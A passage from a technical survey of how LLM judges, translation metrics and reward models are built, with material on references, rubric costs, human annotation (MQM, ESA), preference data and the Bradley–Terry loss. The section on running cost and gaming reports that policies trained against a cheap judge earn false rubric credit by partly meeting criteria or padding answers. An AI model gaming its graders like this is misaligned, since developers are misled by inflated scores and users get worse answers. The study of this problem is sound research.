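Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that references are valuable even when the judge never sees them directly. The traditional objection to references is their cost. An evaluator can pay experts to write them for a fixed test set and reuse them for every system, but a training run may need references for tens of thousands of new prompts. Human-written references are rarely affordable on that scale, but machine-written ones are now very cheap. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had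 DeepSeek-V3 write 60,000 references for about $40.

Shi and colleagues first tested whether references make judges more accurate. Eleven open models chose between two answers on five datasets with human labels, with and without a reference written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Average accuracy was 73.7% without references and 79.1% with them. Much of the gain depended on explaining how to use the reference. An older prompt that included a reference without this explanation raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Weak judges benefited most. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one Qwen model got slightly worse.

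The better judgments also produced better policies. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to imitate DeepSeek's references, then had it judge its own outputs to produce preference pairs for further training. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, the trained model scored 67.5 when it had judged without references and 73.1 when it had judged with them. Using ArmoRM, a specialized reward model, as the judge gave 73.9. Using ROUGE with the same references gave 56.4, so the benefit depended on the judge's ability to interpret the references as well as on the references themselves. For Qwen2.5 7B, references helped less on creative tasks, where a good answer can differ completely from the reference.

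An incomplete reference makes a judge too strict. In a set of 624 answers to factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that a reference-based judge was too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in 5. Most of the strict errors occurred where the reference left out acceptable answers. COMET's low score for "The fire could be stopped" is a milder case of the same problem. The problem may grow during training as the policy becomes better than whoever wrote the references.

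Judges do not always follow the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the new references. The judges became much less reliable because they relied on what they had learned in training, and common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Ignoring the reference is a serious fault when it contains a recent fact that the judge has not learned, even if it may seem desirable when the reference is wrong.

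Gehrmann reports that reference-free translation metrics have improved significantly but still do worse than reference-based ones. Evaluators should normally use trustworthy references where they exist. In training, easily generated references from a stronger model are worth trying for factual tasks, as long as the judge is allowed to accept correct answers that differ from them.

### The form of the output

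A single score suits reporting, tracking and setting pass marks, but without a reference, LLM judges tend to give high scores to almost everything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored answers from 1 to 5, in pairs that GPT-4 had already compared. It gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in about 42.5%. Repeated ratings of the same answer also varied, and even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

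Comparisons often resolve such ties, so they suit selecting outputs and making preference pairs, but the number of calls grows quickly with the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among N outputs takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is 10 for 5 outputs and 120 for 16. Shi and colleagues compared all pairs among five outputs for each of 60,000 prompts, which took 600,000 judgments. Scoring each output separately would have taken 300,000.

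Error spans are marked passages in the output, usually with a type or severity for each error. They show developers what needs fixing, which an average score of 0.82 does not. Adding up the errors gives a single score for ranking or selection. In training, spans can direct the penalty to the faulty words instead of the whole translation, as in TranslateGemma. The extra detail helps only if the scorer marks the right passages.

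Written critiques explain a verdict, which helps people check it. Training usually discards the text and keeps the number, but the critique can still affect that number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small models with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique afterwards gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings. This may be because a weak judge that starts with a mistaken critique then reaches a verdict to match it.

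This result may not justify generating critiques. A language model writes its output in order, so a critique that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. Any advantage over giving the verdict alone must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. If the advantage comes from the instructions, a developer could keep them and stop the judge right after the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts from 0 to 10 usually produced better policies than training on true-or-false verdicts.

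### Running cost and gaming

Reporting a score takes few judge calls compared with training. Testing one system on all of HealthBench takes about 48,000 judgments, one for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has 20,166 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria, and they sampled 16 answers per prompt. If every criterion gets its own call, a single pass through the data takes about 2.4 million calls, as many as testing 50 systems on HealthBench. That would cost about $240 at a hundredth of a cent per call, or about $24,000 at one cent. Giving the judge the whole rubric at once reduces this to about 320,000 calls.

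Chen and colleagues also save money by putting related judgments into one call, using small judges for simple checks, and reserving full reasoning for the hardest ones. Before adopting a cheaper set-up, they score the same answers several times. If the scores for one answer vary about as much as the scores for different answers to the same prompt, the reward is mostly noise.

Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of their 329 criteria to reduce the amount of grading, but grading with Gemma still required about 2.35 million judgments. Because they graded a fixed collection of answers, they could change the weights and select new training examples without running the judge again. Reinforcement learning does not allow this, because the policy keeps producing new answers that need grading.

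Those new answers also make a cheap judge risky. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and much more expensive judge. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its judgments, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator might accept either figure. They then trained a policy against each judge and looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with the weaker judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the end of training,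 with a score of 0.316.

Much of this gaming exploited the way the criteria were written. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, one criterion requires the patient's weight and three laboratory values. Splitting it into four criteria would make partial answers easier to detect but would require more judgments. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges also sometimes give a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice, even when the required content is missing entirely.

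A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves out important faults. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports later results from Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This was probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including particular content, so longer answers had more chances to earn points and lost little for padding or mistakes. The same rubric might have worked well as a one-time measure of models that had never trained on it, since it would not have rewarded them for padding their answers during training.

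## Collecting the human judgments

Once designers decide what a high score should mean, they usually need people to judge real outputs by that standard. Developers train learned scorers on these judgments, and researchers use them to test all kinds of scorers. For a metric, raters typically judge how good each output is, whereas for a reward model they usually choose the better of two.

### Marking errors in translations

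Asking for a single score from 0 to 100 is the cheapest way to rate a translation, but such scores are noisy. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error instead, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. For each error, the translator highlights the words and picks a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. A minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major one adds 5, but a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyze adds 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart, so the weight does not imply that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

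Error Span Annotation (ESA) keeps the highlighting and the severities but drops the categories. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked raters to mark the errors and then, with the marks still visible, give an overall score from 0 to 100.

An example from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, shows how the two methods differ. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian", with the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose a rater marks "Spanish" as a major error, and "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones. The MQM penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, or 6.1 with the lower weight for punctuation. ESA has no formula. The rater sets a slider, with the guidance that 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66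 good and 100 perfect. Lavie and colleagues give this translation 25.

The slider avoids a weakness of adding up errors. If a paragraph contains the same bad sentence twice, the MQM penalty doubles to 14 although the translation is no worse than before, whereas an ESA rater can leave the score at 25. In Kocmi and colleagues' test on English–German translations, the slider scores also ranked systems better than penalties calculated from the same raters' marks did.

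ESA is also cheaper. The typical rater took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM, and the MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour. To check the quality, Kocmi and colleagues compared both methods with an earlier MQM evaluation of the same systems. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each agreed with it on 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems. The comparison covered only one language pair, but WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025.

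A newer version of ESA shows the rater several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) found that showing three at once reduced the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points. A strong translation had a small but consistent effect on the scores of the translations shown beside it. WMT (2026) adopted this method to collect the judgments it tests metrics against. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 raters marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 evaluation, which contains 102,060 rated items from 48 systems. Raters still score each translation separately, but they now see the alternatives first, so the data should also suit reward models better than older metric data did.

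### Second ratings and control items

One rating is a poor estimate of a translation's quality. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a test in which ten people scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of two ratings has a standard error of about 11 points, and the average of ten about 5. Rating each translation twice therefore makes the scores somewhat more accurate, and it also shows how much people disagree, which helps in interpreting a metric's results. Lavie and colleagues treat one of their two human ratings as if it came from a metric and compare it with the other, to see how metrics compare with a person.

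Control items check individual raters. Kocmi and colleagues secretly damaged some translations, for example by changing "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". An attentive rater should give the damaged version a lower score, and raters did so in 86% of cases with ESA and 78% with MQM. WMT now has all raters score one fixed set of translations, which Lavie and colleagues consider more reliable than improvised checks like these. Such checks catch careless raters, but they are not much use when raters share a gap in their knowledge, because two raters who both overlook a mistranslated legal term still agree perfectly.

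### Preference pairs

To collect preference pairs, some projects ask raters only which answer is better, while others also ask how much better it is and why. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 such pairs from Nvidia. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no neutral option, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but could not use LLMs.

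The reported agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept only the three ratings per pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The filter keeps the first three, whose average rounds to −2, so the dataset records near-unanimous support for the first answer even though two of the five people preferred the second, one of them strongly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), an audit of 13 datasets for testing LLM judges, also warns that this selection makes the human raters look more consistent than they were. The 0.89 describes the cleaned dataset, and a new group of raters should not be expected to reach it.

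The written reasons can show when a scorer makes the right choice on the wrong grounds. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' critiques with the human reasons in HelpSteer3. When the judges chose the correct answer, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example about the causes of the French Revolution, a judge called both answers factually correct and chose the better one for its structure. The human rater had chosen it because the other answer contained historical errors. With only two options, a judge can often guess correctly, and the label alone doesn't show whether it guessed. Judges trained to match the human reasons as well as the choices became more accurate.

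Much larger datasets rely on LLMs for most of the labeling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. In the first stage, covering about a million pairs, people verified a "gold" set and LLMs labeled a "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples. The developers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. The second stage had no human raters.

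### Experts or cheaper raters

Crowd workers cost less than professionals, but their judgments of good translations may be almost useless. Freitag and colleagues had both groups rate the same Chinese–English translations from 0 to 6. The professionals put the two human translations first, at 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine translation at 4.03. The crowd workers put a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten, and all their averages were between 4.83 and 5.11. A separate group of professionals using MQM also put both human translations first, so the crowd workers probably missed real differences. Most of the automatic metrics in the study agreed better with the MQM ranking than WMT's human ratings did.

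*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* suggests the same for summaries. Across a range of LLM judges, agreement with a panel of experts ran from 0.133 to 0.550, while agreement with a crowd panel never exceeded 0.053. Different tastes are an unlikely explanation for the crowd's low agreement with the judges. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with up to 39.5% for the judges, and it is hard to believe that readers with any consistent taste would find 16 systems so nearly equal.

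Specialized training seems to matter less than knowing the subject and having a good procedure. Kocmi and colleagues got their ESA results from bilingual speakers and translators, without MQM specialists. For reward models, Liu and colleagues varied the information and tools that raters had. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from a baseline of 71.0. Adding notes on the task and on the qualities of a good answer increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol, which included search engines and LLM assistants, increased it to 3.2. The data for the three versions could differ by up to 0.6 points in quality, which could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain. Paying for labels from people who see only the conversation and the answers may therefore be a waste of money.

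Who should judge also depends on the scorer's purpose. A metric has a fixed definition of quality, so its developers need people who can apply that definition, even if ordinary readers would care about something else. A reward model for a public chatbot should reflect what its users want, and users are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear or a tone is irritating. But most users wouldn't know whether the safe dose of sodium bicarbonate is 150 or 780 milliequivalents. A reasonable compromise is to ask users about style and specialists about content, and to keep the two sets of labels separate so that a high rating for tone can't offset a dangerous error in the dose.

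### Error or difference in taste

Metric developers mostly treat disagreement among raters as error, and for translation the evidence largely supports them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had raters review and edit existing MQM annotations. The annotations improved, mostly because the raters found errors that had been missed in the first pass. Raters can miss many errors. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, one group of MQM professionals marked 3.37 errors per segment and another only 0.53 on the same translations. The two groups still ranked the systems almost identically, presumably because the oversights affected every system about equally, but such gaps would be a serious problem for anyone training a scorer to find errors.

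Some disagreement comes from taste, especially about minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent rounds of professional MQM annotation using the F1 score, which would be 1 if every mark in one round overlapped with a mark in the other. The score was 0.51 for all errors, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement on which segments had no errors was just 0.10. The segments were long, and in several paragraphs of nearly perfect text, one professional will object to a phrase that another accepts. Minor errors matter more as systems improve, because the best systems make few major ones.

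Preferences between chatbot answers leave much more room for taste. If one person wants a two-line answer and another wants a full explanation, neither is wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that large disagreements may arise because the task was too subjective or because raters missed something important, but their filter removes both kinds. This discards information that a reward model could use. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry model should place the two scores about 0.41 apart. If the developer records only the majority's choice, training on many such pairs pushes the scores much further apart, as if almost everyone preferred A. Training the policy on these scores then favors the majority's taste more strongly than the real preferences justify.

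Developers can avoid this by publishing each rater's label separately, which preserves minority views that an average would lose. Anyone who regards disagreement as error can still average the labels. Asking raters to reconsider a sample of disputed cases would also help distinguish mistakes from preferences, since a rater who overlooked a factual error will usually change the verdict when someone points it out, but a rater who likes short answers will not.

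### Whose outputs to label

Data for a metric should come from many different systems. The 2025 WMT evaluation included about 20 translation systems per language pair and concentrated on the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, which avoids paying people to rate near-identical outputs. In 2026, WMT planned to include every submitted system but to sample the weaker ones less and less. This suits a contest, where the order at the top matters most, but a metric developer also needs enough bad translations for the metric to detect them.

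Data for a reward model should resemble what its policy will write, since a mismatch can make the reward model much less useful. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, some with only 2 billion parameters, and the two answers in a pair always came from different models. During training, a policy's attempts all come from one model and usually differ less. Choosing the most varied outputs, as WMT does, would make this mismatch worse, because the data would contain few of the small differences that the reward model later has to score.

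The obvious solution is to label samples from the policy, and to label new ones as training changes it. That is expensive with human raters, so most developers reuse at least some old data. Liu and colleagues spend their labeling budget on the pairs their reward model gets wrong, but they draw those pairs from existing public datasets, which may contain nothing like the policy's latest outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a second model to score their judge's critiques. The critiques changed during training, so the researchers kept updating the second model with new comparisons between the critiques and human reasons.

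### Labels made by AI

Human judgments are expensive, so many researchers don't collect them. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. LLMs and existing metrics can produce labels at a tiny fraction of the cost, but a scorer trained on those labels also learns the mistakes in them.

Labeling mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. GPT-4 supplied the labels for two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang, Zeng and colleagues put its accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. At that rate, a dataset of 40,000 pairs would contain 5,600 wrong labels. If the errors were random, a reward model could still learn the correct preferences from the other 34,400. But GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, so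 many of the errors probably favor the same kinds of answers and would not average out. GPT-4 also supplied some of the correct answers in RewardBench, so a reward model may score higher on that test for having learned GPT-4's preferences.

Metrics can pass on their errors in the same way. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation system on preferences that come from a metric instead of from people. Human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved, so metric labels can be useful. But if a developer used COMET to label pairs for a reward model, "The fire could be stopped", which scored 0.19, would be ranked below almost any wording closer to the reference. The reward model would learn to give such paraphrases low scores, and its users might never know that COMET was the cause.

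Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that public preference labels, many of which come from LLMs, are often wrong. In an early version of their project, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the small starting set. Later, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, then added these pairs to the training data. The average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing those labels should help only if they were wrong more often than right.

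Asking LLMs to relabel the data achieved little. In a test of one round of the process, filtering new pairs with LLMs alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. Showing the LLMs similar pairs with human labels added about 0.9. These LLMs were from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better unaided. The second stage keeps a pair without further checks if the current reward model already agrees with the existing label, so a bias shared by the label and the reward model can go unnoticed in millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues partly guard against this with a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

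LLMs are even weaker at marking errors in translations. Almaghout and colleagues tested four, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.44 for overlap with human marks, compared with 0.51 between humans. For minor errors, the best score was 0.17, about half the human figure. At least 80% of the character positions the LLMs gave for errors did not match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

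A compromise is to let a metric mark the likely errors and have people correct the marks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) tested this with ESA and reports that raters marked 1.6 errors per segment with this help and 0.5 without it. Skipping segments where the metric found no errors saved 24% of the budget. However, raters may accept false marks or stop looking for errors that the metric missed. The study therefore included damaged translations in which the metric had marked nothing, to check whether raters were still reading carefully. Skipping segments removes this protection, because no rater sees the errors that the metric missed in them.

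Machine labels also look more trustworthy than they are because they are consistent. In the *Hy-MT3* test, scores from ten runs of an LLM-based scorer had an average standard deviation of 3.31 points, compared with 15.57 for the ten people. That small spread can easily be mistaken for accuracy, but it reflects only the LLM's random errors and not its biases.

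## Training the scorer

To build either a learned metric or a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its numbers fit human judgments. The main difference is in the loss, since a metric is usually trained to reproduce people's ratings, and a reward model only to predict which of two outputs people preferred.

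### Regression on human ratings

Statisticians call the first approach regression. Let M be the metric's score for a translation, given the source text and usually a reference, and let h be the human rating. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, give the loss for COMET and MetricX as the average over the training data of

(M − h)².

If a rater gave a translation 25 out of 100, a prediction of 40 has a squared error of 225 and a prediction of 30 has a squared error of 25. If three people rated another translation 60, 75 and 90, the prediction with the lowest total squared error is their mean, 75. With enough data, random differences between raters therefore average out, and the metric's scores stay on the raters' scale, so a score of 75 estimates the average rating people would give.

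Some raters are consistently stricter than others. Developers often correct for this by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. According to Tan and Monz, earlier work on MetricX found that this correction makes the metric better at judging single translations but can make it worse at ranking systems. One possible reason is that a rater who received mostly weak translations looks strict, so the correction removes a real difference in quality.

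*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how to build a metric of this kind. MetricX-25 succeeds the metric that the TranslateGemma team used. Its developers started from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and modified it to read the whole text at once instead of from left to right. The model averages its internal representations of all the words and converts the average into a score.

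The scorer's input contains the source, the translation, a reference if there is one, and the names of the languages. For some languages, it also names the country. In one example, the target is British English, and the translation has the American spelling "draft" where the reference has "draught". The country matters even more for translation between two dialects, because many words stay the same and could look untranslated if the country weren't given.

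Training has two stages of 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step. The first stage uses WMT ratings from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-experts between 2015 and 2023 and corrected for raters' strictness. The second stage uses an equal mix of professional MQM scores and the uncorrected WMT ratings. A label in the input marks which kind of score to predict, so one model can learn both. The 0 to 100 ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM scores exist for only seven.

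Both stages also include a small share of artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source or translations with missing punctuation. The systems in the WMT data rarely produce these, so a metric trained only on real output might never learn to give them low scores.

The non-expert ratings were useful, even though crowd workers are poor judges of good translations. On single English–German translations from 2024, a model trained only on non-expert ratings agreed with professionals on 50.4% of pairs, and one trained only on MQM scores agreed on 54.7%. Training on the non-expert ratings first and MQM second gave 55.4%, and the full recipe gave 55.7%. Results for ranking whole systems were less consistent. For English–Spanish, the model trained only on non-expert ratings did best, at 82.1%, and the full recipe did worst, at 77.9%. Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment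 only once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs. If people preferred output A to output B, and the Bradley–Terry model gave that choice a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), the loss for the pair is

−ln p = ln(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of 1, for example, gives a loss of 0.31. The last column below shows how strongly training pushes the two rewards apart, measured by the size of the loss's slope, 1 − p.

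| Reward of preferred output minus reward of rejected output | Predicted probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore affect training the most, and pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin affect it very little.

### Why rewards have no fixed zero

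The loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, so it does not determine their level. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the output, and add it to every reward, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding 10 to a reward model's scores for all answers about cooking and subtracting 10 from its scores for all answers about law would not change its training loss. Both outputs in a training pair answer the same prompt, so their scores shift by the same amount, and the loss depends only on the difference between them. With regression, such shifts can change the loss. If a metric's predictions are perfect, adding c to all of them raises the squared error from 0 to c².

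The constant also has no effect on common methods for training a policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt as its baseline. It makes output i, with reward R_i, more or less likely according to its advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

In GRPO, adding c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x raises the mean by c(x) and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages stay the same. The TranslateGemma team used 5.0 minus the MetricX score as a reward, but with GRPO, 25 minus the score would have worked equally well.

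Many methods also penalize the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. For each prompt, they maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

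where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, with equal probability, and β is 1. With rewards of 3 and 2, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, and it does exactly the same with rewards of −7 and −8.

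Direct preference optimization relies on this cancellation. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are too many possible outputs. But β ln Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss, and developers can train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

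### Pass marks need a scale

Raw rewards therefore may not be comparable across prompts, which is harmless in training and best-of-N selection but a problem for pass marks. For example, an answer about cooking might get a reward of 2 while a much better answer about law gets −8. A calibration curve cannot fix this, because it gives the same score to any two answers with the same reward, even if one is a good answer to its prompt and the other is a bad answer to a different prompt.

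In practice the offsets are probably not arbitrary. One network scores every prompt, so similar prompts are likely to have similar offsets, and a high reward may well be some evidence of absolute quality. But the training does not guarantee this, so a developer who needs a pass mark should check the rewards against absolute human ratings for each kind of prompt.

Some newer reward models have even less of an absolute scale. *GRRM* (2026) presents one that reads a group of translations together and ranks them, because models that score translations separately often miss small differences between them. With this approach, the best translation in a bad group can still get a high score. *GRRM* acknowledges this and suggests adding an absolute measure of quality.

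A scorer with an absolute scale still needs a carefully chosen pass mark. The 2026 WMT evaluation asked participants to detect translations without errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) did this without training a model. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score, with its reasoning turned off, and chose a pass mark using older human ratings. Some of the set-ups they compared were about equally good at separating good translations from bad ones, but differed in how quickly their accuracy fell when the pass mark was slightly wrong. They looked for a set-up with a wide range of acceptable pass marks, even if its peak accuracy was somewhat lower, because WMT had changed its rating method and the best pass mark might have moved. This is sensible whenever a pass mark has to keep working after the data used to set it is out of date.

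### Training a metric on preferences

Metric developers can also use the Bradley–Terry loss. Tan and Monz turned WMT ratings into preference pairs and trained a metric called ReMedy on them. They argue that human ratings are too inconsistent for regression. Pairs remove some of the inconsistency, since a strict rater who takes 10 points off both translations doesn't change the difference between them. But the pairs still contain the ratings' other errors. If two ratings each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 14, which can easily reverse the order of two similar translations.

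When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter version with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, its rewards kept growing, reaching an average of 17.18 with a standard deviation of 5.37. They attribute this to the loss falling when all rewards rise, but the proof above shows that raising all rewards equally leaves the loss unchanged, because every gap stays the same. Widening the gaps does lower the loss. For example, doubling all the rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which reduces the loss for a correctly ordered pair from 0.31 to 0.13. This would explain the large spread. The average presumably drifted because the loss does not constrain it.

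The remedy was to penalize rewards above 3 or below −3 by 0.1 times the square of the excess. A reward of 5, for example, receives a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. With the penalty, the average reward was 1.33 and the standard deviation was 0.50. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.9% in ranking pairs of systems and from 52.2% to 54.9% on single translations. The lower average cannot have caused the improvement in system rankings, because all the systems translated the same texts and a shared offset cancels when they are compared. Perhaps a few extreme rewards had previously dominated some systems' averages.

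The penalty only partly fixes the scale, because rewards can still shift freely between −3 and 3. Tan and Monz finally map the rewards to a range from 0 to 1 with a curve that spreads the scores as evenly as possible. They call this calibration, but it does not use human ratings, so a score of 0.8 does not mean people would give the translation 80 out of 100.

ReMedy still ranks translations well. A version with the same base model as the 2022 COMET ranked 85.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% for COMET, and was right on 55.4% of single translations, compared with 54.5%. The Bradley–Terry loss probably isn't the reason. On the same test, the 2-billion-parameter version without the penalty did worse than COMET on both measures, although its base model was about four times as large. The penalty seems to matter at least as much as the choice between training on ratings and training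 on pairs.

### Scorers that write a critique

Some scorers keep the layer that predicts the next word, so they can write a critique of the output before giving a score or verdict. Reinforcement learning can train them without examples of good critiques. The scorer writes several critiques of the same pair of answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more likely. *Remedy-R* (2025) applies the same approach to a translation metric, with rewards based on human preferences between translations.

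A judge rewarded only for its verdict is also rewarded when it reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that right answers with bad reasoning are common among judges but rare in mathematics, so they added a bonus for critiques that made the same main points as the human rater. The reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with a matching critique, where λ is between 0 and 1.

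Suppose a scorer writes four critiques of one pair. Three reach the right verdict, but only one of those gives the right reasons.

| | Reward for verdict only | Advantage | Reward with λ = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right reasons | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

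With the bonus, training reinforces the sound critique five times as much as each of the two lucky guesses, instead of reinforcing all three equally.

Another language model has to judge whether a critique matches the human rater's reasons. In a small test on 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly when asked directly whether a critique was right. When it instead compared the critique's main points with the human rater's, it was right 86% of the time. This is a strong argument for collecting written reasons along with preferences.

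Most preference datasets contain no such reasons, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward for a critique. They used regression with squared error, the usual way to train a metric. Together, the bonus and this second model raised a 7-billion-parameter scorer's average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which does not match its seven individual scores.) Each training step took 26% longer. Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong reduced the average to 62.8%.

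Critiques may not be worthwhile in a small scorer. Three ordinary reward models with 8 billion parameters, which output only a number, averaged between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same tests. A critique-writing scorer with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary one with 70 billion. These models also differ in training data and base model, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of when critiques become worthwhile.

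### A translation metric trained by reinforcement learning

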